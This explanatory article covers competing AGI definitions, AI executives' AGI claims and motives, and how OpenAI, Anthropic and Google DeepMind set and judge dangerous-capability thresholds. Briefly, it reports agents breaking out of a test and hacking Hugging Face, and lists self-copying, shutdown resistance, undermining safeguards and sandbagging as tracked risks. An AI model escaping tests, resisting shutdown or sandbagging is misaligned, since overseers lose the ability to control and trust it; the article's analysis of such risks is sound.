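# Claims of artificial general intelligence and dangerous-capability thresholds for frontier AI models

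## What do "AGI" and "dangerous-capability threshold" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Researchers have not agreed on a definition or a test for it. A dangerous-capability threshold is a narrower concept. It is a written description of something a model can do, or help someone do, that could cause severe harm. The developer that publishes it commits to specified safeguards for any model that reaches it. Both terms are mostly applied to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

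Sometimes a company applies both terms to the same model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a press briefing that week, "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, states that with suitable tools and access, the model can find zero-days, which are security flaws that have no fix because the software's maintainers don't know about them. It can also work out how to use these flaws to break in, even on many well-defended systems and without step-by-step human direction.

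Testers can check the statement about security flaws, at least in principle, by trying the model on well-protected software. Brockman's statement is harder to check because its meaning depends on how the listener defines AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he named no definition, test or standard of evidence.

### Three ways to define AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper for systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, later of Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). Neither offered a way to measure AGI. Later definitions try to supply one, variously starting from the economy, a scale of human skill, or the psychology of intelligence.

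OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in **economic** terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Business Standard observed in an article on Astra, this sets two conditions: the system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing every action. The charter does not specify which humans the system must outperform (the average worker or the best in each trade), how to count "most" (by jobs, hours or wages), or whether manual work counts. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), kept AGI in the company's mission but added no definition.

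*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, describes other problems with the economic approach. Some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. A system also produces economic value only once it is in use, so if a law or public unease kept a fully capable system idle, it would have no economic effect to measure. Morris and colleagues prefer to judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.

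**Graded.** Their own proposal replaces the single finishing line with a grid. One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people who already have the relevant skill. (Only adults fluent in English count for a test of English writing.) The other is generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. A general system must cover a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". Above a level zero for ordinary software, the performance levels are:

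- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

On this grid, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. The chatbots of September 2023 were general but only "Emerging". The performance axis matters here because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued in 2023 that the breadth of such chatbots already made them AGI. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth without reliability is not enough.

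A system's general rating depends on its minimum performance over most tasks, so a "Competent AGI" may still be superhuman at a few of them. They placed the charter's definition much higher, near "Virtuoso AGI". They did not say which tasks count or what share a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably short of 100%, since individual people's abilities also vary across tasks.

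Three years later, Google DeepMind still had no finished test. Burnell and colleagues write that there is "no clear framework" for measuring progress toward AGI, and propose a starting point. Their proposal divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and compares a system's score on each with the range of human scores. The comparison group is now a cross-section of adults with at least an upper secondary education instead of "skilled adults", which lowers the bar for uncommon skills.

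**Psychometric.** *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It rejects economic measures, including the profit-based one that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used, because a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. Its definition is modelled on human intelligence testing and uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists derived the theory from more than a century of research into which test scores rise and fall together. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory, leaving out physical skills. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a system must score 100% to qualify as AGI.

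| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

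These scores are for two older models that stronger ones have since replaced. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two on the definition's website, so readers can't use the table to judge how Astra would score.

The neat decimal scoring also obscures how much the result depends on judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues intend people to grade the tasks by hand, and accept that graders may reach different totals and that other weights would be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, makes a related criticism. The list of abilities has some independence because it comes from a theory that was not written with AI in mind, but the assessor still chooses how to adapt human tests to machines, how to add up the results, and under what conditions to test memory.

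### One model, three verdicts

Suppose a developer builds a model that writes software better than any human programmer. It is also somewhat better than a typical practitioner at most other desk work, provided the job fits into one session. It retains nothing when the session ends, so it cannot learn a client's habits or get better at a task by doing it for a month.

There is a fair case that this is AGI under the charter. If employers can divide most of the valuable work into pieces that each fit in one session, the model outperforms people at most of it. Someone who thinks most jobs depend on experience built up over weeks would disagree, and the charter's wording does not settle the question.

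On the Google DeepMind grid, the model is superhuman at programming and probably "Competent" overall. The overall rating is open to dispute because Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality.

Hendrycks and colleagues would say no. A system with full marks on the other nine abilities and zero for long-term memory storage would score 90%. They discuss almost exactly this case and say the high total would hide a form of "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

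Engineers might fix the weakness without changing the model, by having the surrounding software save notes after each session and load them before the next. In a test, this software is called the harness, and it supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", because they can mask a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness.

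### From a threat model to a safeguard

Developers set their capability thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that also covers how they test for a capability and what they must do if they find it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to Astra. It covers harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under it, OpenAI tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical.

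OpenAI tracks a capability area only if it meets several criteria. The company must be able to identify a plausible way the capability could lead to severe harm, and to measure the capability with tests that closely track its potential to cause that harm. The harm must be new, meaning nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools available around 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

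From there the work runs from an imagined harm to a test and then to a precaution. Cybersecurity gives a short example.

1. *Threat model.* This is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and through whom. A lone attacker picks an industrial system as a target. A model finds a zero-day in its software and writes the code to exploit it. The attacker gets in before the maintainers know that there is anything to repair.
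2. *Capability threshold.* The hard part of that story is finding and exploiting the flaw, which normally takes scarce expertise. So the threshold describes a model that can do this in many well-protected systems without human help.
3. *Evaluation.* An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers cannot stage the disaster itself, so they look for the hard part under controlled conditions.
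4. *Safeguard.* If the model has the capability, the developer must lower the risk, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests, by monitoring its use or by restricting access. For Astra, OpenAI reserved its strongest cyber tools for an approved group of security experts, as the Hindustan Times reported.

When the developer releases the model, it reports the test results and the safeguards in a document known as a system card.

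Most errors in applying a threshold can arise when it is turned into an evaluation, because a test rarely matches the capability exactly. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes two of the tests that OpenAI used. ExploitBench measures whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model can find unknown flaws, which is half of what the threshold describes. Public tests also tend to leak into training data, so OpenAI built an internal test from serious flaws that had only recently become known. OpenAI combined its automated tests with expert assessments. The harness also matters, because testers may underestimate a model if poor tools cause it to fail at something that a well-equipped attacker could get it to do.

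All three definitions of AGI require a model to do well across many areas, whether "most" work, a "wide range" of tasks or ten equally weighted abilities, whereas a dangerous-capability threshold describes one route to harm. The forgetful programmer imagined above could cross the cybersecurity threshold within a single session, despite its poor memory. Hendrycks and colleagues define two such dangerous systems separately from AGI. "Cyberwarfare AI" can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, and "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. They note that such systems can arrive before or after AGI.

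## What have AI company leaders said about reaching AGI, and why do they say it?

By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, leaders of AI companies had disagreed for years about when AGI would come and whether it already had. Some claimed it had arrived, more forecast a date, and a few dismissed the term. Altman has done all three, and has more than once changed his answer within days.

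### Altman's answers

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", but in the same week he told Bloomberg that AGI was "a very sloppy term" (*Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years*, 2025). According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he preferred OpenAI's own five-level scale and said that, for each level, you could find people who would call it AGI. Two weeks later, amid rumours that OpenAI had secretly made its breakthrough, he asked fans to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025).

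At a conference in June, he said that "mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter" (AI Magazine, 2025). In August, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". According to Newsio (2025), his reasons were that everyone defines it differently and that one common definition, AI that does a significant amount of the world's work, depends on what that work is, which keeps changing.

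In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) links this retreat to GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. However, Altman had belittled the term in January and June, before GPT-5 was released, so the disappointment may have encouraged him to repeat the point but cannot have given him the idea.

Sam Altman soon returned to larger claims, suggesting in a late 2025 podcast that AGI might already have whooshed by, according to Windows Central. In early 2026 he said in a Forbes profile, *The Alchemist of AI*, that OpenAI had basically built AGI or was very close. A few days later he told the magazine that he had meant "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs (techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reproduces both remarks). Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and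 major backer, laughed at the claim. According to iTiger's *Sam Altman's Expanding Empire*, he thought AGI was still a long way off and said that neither he nor Altman could declare it.

The forecasts grew more definite that summer. In July, Altman judged that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 nearly qualified, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In August, he told TIME that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026, as Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reported. At a customer preview of Astra, he said he expected it to invent things that matter, which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, 2026).

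Around the same time, Altman again dismissed the term AGI. A Chinese business report, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, says he called it an irrelevant marketing term in an attempt to cool the celebration after Brockman's announcement. AInauten, a news digest, puts the remark days before the launch. The earlier date is more plausible, because Altman discussed reaching AGI in a podcast episode, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, which Sources' *Trailer* had announced for September 1. If so, Brockman, the company's president, made his announcement two days after Altman called the term irrelevant, so Altman was not correcting him.

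### Huang's claims and other leaders' forecasts

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has claimed more often than any other AI company leader that AGI has arrived. He said so in March 2026 and again in September, about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Expansión noted that in September he gave no specific definition of AGI and no further evidence.

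On Nvidia's August 26 earnings call, he had given outsiders more to examine. He said the industry had achieved AGI for many tasks, but conceded that it had not agreed on what intelligence is or how to measure it. 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) describes the result he relied on, a 100% score by Nvidia's AVO system on ARC-AGI-3, which places an AI agent in an unfamiliar game without giving it the rules or the goal.

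AVO used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% without Nvidia's additions. Nvidia did not retrain the model but added a memory that persists when its working context fills up, and a supervising program that watches for repetition and pushes the agent towards another strategy. The gain therefore came from the harness. A few hours after Nvidia's announcement, François Chollet, the test's creator, pointed out that the company had cleared the public demonstration games, which is not the same as scoring 100% on the benchmark. Huang later called the milestone meaningless, 钛媒体 reports.

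Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", which he said could arrive by 2027. Goldman lists his remark with others that predate the retreat of 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the world was "on the cusp" of AGI. Mark Zuckerberg committed to building "full general intelligence" at Meta but did not forecast when it would arrive. Elon Musk thought his company xAI might reach AGI as soon as 2025 or 2026. By September 2025, he expected AI to surpass the smartest human within a year, according to Fortune (2025).

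Other OpenAI leaders have given a percentage. Mark Chen, who heads its research, told TIME in August 2026 that the company was about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae cautions that this was an internal estimate, not a measurement. Brockman had given the same figure in the spring, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*. The figure stayed the same for months while the people quoting it described rapid progress, so it probably just means "most of the way".

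The table lists the main statements in order. Words in quotation marks are the speaker's own, and the rest are paraphrased or translated. A dash means the coverage of the statement includes no definition or evidence.

| Speaker and date | Kind | Words | Definition given | Evidence given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | Forecast | "confident we know how to build AGI" | "As we have traditionally understood it" | — | Altman |
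| Hassabis, by August 2025 | Forecast | "on the cusp" | — | — | Goldman |
| Zuckerberg, by August 2025 | Aim | "building full general intelligence" | — | — | Goldman |
| Altman, August 2025 | Dismissal | "not a super useful term" | Discusses one based on work and finds it flawed | Continuing growth in capability | Newsio |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Forecast | AI will beat people "in almost everything" by 2027 | Breadth of tasks | — | Fortune |
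| Musk, September 2025 | Forecast | AI will surpass the smartest human by 2026 | The smartest human | — | Fortune |
| Altman, early 2026 | Arrival, then withdrawn | "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it" | — | — | techyes |
| Huang, March 2026 | Arrival | AGI has been achieved | — | — | Tom's Hardware |
| Brockman, spring 2026 | Forecast | 80% of the way | — | Models are "smart and capable" but "not fully connected to the world" | techyes |
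| Chen, August 2026 | Forecast | About 80% of the way | — | Internal estimate | Infobae |
| Altman, August 2026 | Forecast | A system he will consider AGI by the end of 2026 | His own judgement | Expects Astra to invent new things | Infobae |
| Huang, August 2026 | Arrival | Achieved for many tasks | None; says nobody agrees on one | AVO's score on ARC-AGI-3 | 新智元 |
| Altman, about September 1, 2026 | Dismissal | An irrelevant marketing term | — | — | 钛媒体 |
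| Huang, September 2026 | Arrival | Astra is AGI | None | None | Expansión |

None of the claims of arrival comes with a definition that someone else could apply to the same model and get an answer.

### What a promise does

Sociologists who study new technologies explain such statements by treating promises about technology as a way to get something done, whatever their merits as predictions. Harro van Lente developed much of this account in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, describes the wider field.

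The process starts when someone's description of the future attracts investors, recruits and partners who would not have come for the present product. Their money and labour go into building what the speaker described, which can help make the promise come true. Once backers have accepted the promise, they expect progress, and the speaker must deliver or explain the delay. Competitors feel pressure to join in because they fear being left behind. Van Lente described this as promises turning into requirements.

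In its early years, OpenAI used the goal of building AGI to recruit leading researchers, often for much less money than competitors offered. Altman told Bloomberg that the pitch was "just come build AGI". He thought it worked because the goal was heretical at the time, so it put off nearly everyone except original thinkers. The goal then became part of the company's culture. Goldman writes that the head of sales named her team "AGI Sherpas" and that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!"

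The promise of AGI also won OpenAI allies. Its agreement with Microsoft once attached contractual consequences to a declaration of AGI. Goldman cites a Wired report that people inside OpenAI debated whether to publish a paper on measuring AI progress, since it might complicate a later declaration. If the report is right, OpenAI's interest in being able to declare AGI had begun to affect how openly it discussed ways to test such a claim.

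The speaker may be sincere under this account. A founder has good reason to tell investors that AGI will arrive next year, whether or not they believe it.

### Funding rounds and share listings

According to 钛媒体, companies have an incentive to claim progress toward AGI because they need capital to buy the computing power for AGI-class systems, and capital flows to whichever company looks closest to the milestone. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Futurism had made a similar point about Altman's January 2025 blog post, which suited a company that was telling investors it could succeed with more money and more machines.

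By August 2026 OpenAI had a more immediate reason to impress investors. It was preparing to list its shares at a target valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and Anthropic had overtaken it. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion and filed a confidential draft prospectus on June 1. Its annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, against $40 billion for OpenAI, according to 钛媒体. 新智元 argues that Altman had to invoke AGI before OpenAI's listing. He also admitted missteps in the TIME interview in which he gave the end-of-2026 date, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026).

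Anthropic's success complicates this explanation, because the company raised money at the higher valuation even though its leader, Amodei, avoids the word "AGI". His term "powerful AI" arguably makes the same promise, and his description of it as a "country of geniuses in a data center", which Fortune put in a headline in January 2026, is ambitious. But Anthropic's revenue had also grown sevenfold in seven months, which gave investors less need to rely on a promise.

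A second difficulty is that commentators also attribute the dismissals to self-interest. Shay Boloor, a market strategist, told Goldman that dropping the term was "very healthy" because markets reward execution. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told her that Altman was trying to avoid regulation, and that it was smarter for companies to discuss AGI privately with investors. Either may be right. But if claiming AGI attracts money, and disowning it also attracts money or keeps regulators away, the commercial explanation fits anything an executive says, so executives' statements can't be evidence for or against it.

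The incentives do explain why the claims are so vague. Siegler, commenting on Brockman's announcement, saw no downside for a company in using AGI as a marketing term. Without a stated definition, nobody can prove the speaker wrong. Huang is in a similar position, since Nvidia sells chips to companies pursuing AGI and he made his August claim in front of shareholders.

### Do they simply believe it?

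The rival explanation is that people inside these companies see fast progress and say so. OpenAI's own figures give this some support. OpenAI (2026) reports that at the start of the year its median researcher by usage made only modest use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision). By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000 worth. The agents' total running time was below the hours people worked until June, but by mid-August it was 3.1 times as great.

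Anyone who watched that happen in one summer might well feel that AGI was near. But the figures measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, and agents can run for a long time without producing much of value. OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities and judge the results.

Another point in favour of sincerity is that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a narrower goal, an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and said in August that Astra met it, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). OpenAI was judging its own work, but the goal had a date and described a job. Altman's broader forecasts have done worse. In late 2024 he said AGI might come in 2025, as Goldman records, and in August 2026 he was still placing it a few months ahead.

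Several kinds of evidence could help to separate belief from salesmanship.

- **Private statements.** Internal forecasts and board papers would show whether executives tell colleagues the same thing as reporters. A prospectus is also useful, because a company can face legal liability for misleading investors in it. If OpenAI's prospectus repeated the end-of-2026 date as a firm expectation, that would be stronger evidence of belief than any interview.
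- **Timing.** Salesmanship predicts that claims grow bolder before a funding round whatever the models are doing. Sincere reporting predicts that they follow internal results and become more cautious after a disappointment. Companies tend to raise money on the strength of new models, so the two often coincide, and the useful cases are those where they come apart.
- **A test fixed in advance.** 钛媒体 proposes one for the end of 2026. OpenAI should be able to point to an internal system that clearly outperforms people on a broad set of valuable tasks, with the tasks sampled independently instead of picked for a demonstration. Otherwise, the article concludes, the 80% was marketing.
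- **Costly conduct.** Speakers who believe their own claims should accept losses because of them. OpenAI did slow parts of its research and delay a major training run in 2026, and Altman told Sources that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum". But this followed an incident in which its agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so it would have had reason to slow down whatever he thought about AGI.

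Company leaders' belief in rapid progress looks genuine, since OpenAI has reorganised much of its research around agents. Whether they call that progress AGI is harder to explain by the models' capabilities. Altman changed his answer within days in January 2025 and again in early 2026, probably too quickly for new results to be the cause.

### From AGI to superintelligence

As AGI came to seem close, executives moved their grander promises to other terms, mainly superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence also has no agreed test. The change was visible by December 2024, when Altman predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". Heath, in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier claim that AGI could "elevate humanity". A month later, Altman wrote that OpenAI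 knew how to build AGI and was turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

The terms then became less distinct. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from autumn 2025, Altman described OpenAI's goal as building "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as if they were much the same. Others in the industry used "superintelligence" for systems that beat people in a single field, a definition AlphaFold would already meet. Goldman quotes one chief executive who expected many such systems instead of one all-knowing machine.

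At a summit in New Delhi in early 2026, Altman said that AGI felt "pretty close" and that superintelligence might be only a few years off, Mint reported. By July he was talking about the singularity, the supposed point at which AI overtakes people and improves too quickly for them to predict or control. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he told a podcast, according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. He spoke days after news of the Hugging Face hack, but an expert cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, did not accept the hack as proof of the singularity. Hassabis had said in May that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. Huang, who says that AGI has arrived, dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*.

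Talk of the singularity rests on the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Pachocki's AI research intern is meant as a step toward this. This promise is easier to check than the others, because outsiders can ask how much of the research the systems do, how good it is and whether progress speeds up as a result.

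## How does a developer decide that a model has crossed a threshold?

Placing a model above a danger threshold takes more work than calling it AGI, which an executive can do in an interview and retract a few days later. At OpenAI, staff test the model and compare the results with scores they set in advance. An internal committee then reviews the evidence, and the chief executive or someone he names makes the final decision. These rules are in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the company was apparently still using version 2, dated April 15, 2025, when it rated Astra.

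In the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI said it was becoming more careful as its systems got "closer to AGI". None of the thresholds in version 2 mentions AGI.

### Choosing which dangers to track

OpenAI's framework covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI fully tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm that people could already cause in 2021 still counts as "net new" if a model makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker.

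In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear weapons, despite their severity, to a lower list called Research Categories, which has no High or Critical level. It reasoned that fissile material is hard to get and that the key expertise is classified, so it cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. The list also includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, undermine its own safeguards, and deliberately underperform in tests (sandbagging). OpenAI says that some of these need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. This reason is practical, but it means that a danger can stay off the main list because nobody yet knows how to test for it.

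OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It argued that the problem needs remedies across society and does not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that society has to respond too but did not think this excused OpenAI. He pointed out that version 1 of the framework had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act.

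OpenAI returned to part of the subject a year later, when it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026, to meet Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers "harmful manipulation", including interference in elections. OpenAI sets no levels for it and thinks that monitoring a model after release will work better than testing it beforehand.

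The *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Yet its top cybersecurity tier is worded almost exactly like the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI therefore uses nearly the same description of a dangerous model for two levels of harm whose dollar amounts differ by at least a factor of 100. The descriptions probably come from experts' views of which capabilities are alarming rather than from a calculation of how much damage each could do.

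### High and Critical

OpenAI sets High and Critical capability levels for AI that improves AI and for the two areas below. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | Gives novices (people with a basic technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the top US category of bioweapon risks; or, connected to laboratory equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
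| **Cybersecurity** | Removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | With tools, finds unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and builds working exploits for them, with no human help; or, from a high-level goal alone, plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
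| **What OpenAI must do** | Secure the model, and have strong safeguards against misuse in place before release | Protect the model during development too, and halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

In biology, the High and Critical levels differ in kind as well as degree. A model reaches High if it can help beginners create known threats, and Critical if it can help experts create new ones or can work alone. In principle, a model could help a professional virologist design a new threat but still be a poor teacher for a beginner, in which case it would be Critical without meeting the description of High.

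### From test scores to a decision

The procedure applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to agents that only staff will use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones, and to updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI describes these steps:

1. **Automated tests.** Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best harness available, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it.
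2. **A report on capabilities.** Staff send the results, with any doubts about them, to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more evidence.
3. **Deeper studies.** These can include attempts by human experts to misuse the model, laboratory trials and tests by outside organisations.
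4. **A report on safeguards.** This lists the ways in which the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works, and the risk that remains. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.
5. **The final decision.** The chief executive, or a person he designates, accepts or rejects the group's recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the decision.

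A test score alone cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, as the tests for biological weapons show. OpenAI divides the making of such a weapon into five stages, from idea to release, and tests the model's knowledge at each, including how to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. A model may answer every question correctly and still not help someone with no laboratory experience very much. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group therefore uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests are. It can decide that a model with a worrying score is still below the threshold.

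The committee has limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. OpenAI states that the committee cannot "filibuster" a release. Within the framework, only the board's committee can overrule the chief executive.

The process has since changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to the public. This is stricter than a single review before release. But OpenAI also writes that its decisions about whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas in 2025 the group's assessment of safeguards was a fixed step. The phrase may be loose drafting in a blog post, but if OpenAI meant it literally, the group's review has become optional for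 some decisions.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind do it

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, three months before OpenAI published its framework. The policy began as a set of commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were well short of the thresholds. If a model passed a threshold, Anthropic could deploy it only after putting the required safeguards in place and checking that the model did not need stronger ones.

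Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do at each level of capability. Anthropic now publishes its safety goals in a "roadmap" and grades its own progress in public, but describes the goals as "nonbinding" (Anthropic, 2026). Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it explains how the models' capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards fit together and estimates the overall risk.

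The policy still contains thresholds, which for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (new weapons). Anthropic (2026) rewrote CB-2 in version 3.3, on May 26, to match its threat model more closely. Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

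Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Each marks the point where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. The company runs early-warning tests intended to flag a model before it reaches one, and then plans a response, such as tighter security or limits on release. Anthropic described Google DeepMind's first framework as broadly similar to its own.

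METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the elements such policies share include conditions for halting development and an intention to test models' full capabilities. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies on halting have since diverged. OpenAI still requires a halt for Critical models until it has specified suitable safeguards. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it can still choose to pause development even when the policy does not require it.

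### "Many", "hardened" and "meaningful"

Outsiders can hold a company to a threshold only if they can tell when a model has met it. OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, offers a good check of a threshold's wording. On November 5, 2026, the company released the model to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. It also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

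The numbers are large, but the threshold concerns "many" *systems*, and these flaws are in two pieces of software. The Linux kernel runs on very many servers and devices, though, so an exploit for it arguably opens many systems at once. The threshold also requires the model to work "without human intervention", and CNA's summary does not make clear how much the researchers contributed. OpenAI may well have other evidence that settles both points. A reader could not confirm the rating from the published figures alone without first deciding what the threshold's terms mean.

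OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical threshold to "hardened" targets, but OpenAI gives no standard for either term. A security team could plausibly put the same hospital network in either group.

In biology, most of the uncertainty is in the word "meaningful". Imagine a trial in which 5% of novices complete a difficult laboratory task with the tools of 2021, and 15% complete it with a model's help. The model has tripled the success rate, but 85% of the people using it still fail. OpenAI does not say how large an improvement would count as meaningful. The comparison with 2021 is more precise, and it means a developer cannot call a new model harmless just because it adds little to last year's.

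More precise rules have their own problems. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, tied one measure to tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and called for a safety margin based on a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and that it could not confidently predict the margin. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal, extended the interval to six months and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. But because the rules were exact, Anthropic could identify and publicly report breaches such as the three-day delay, which it could not have measured against a promise to test "regularly".

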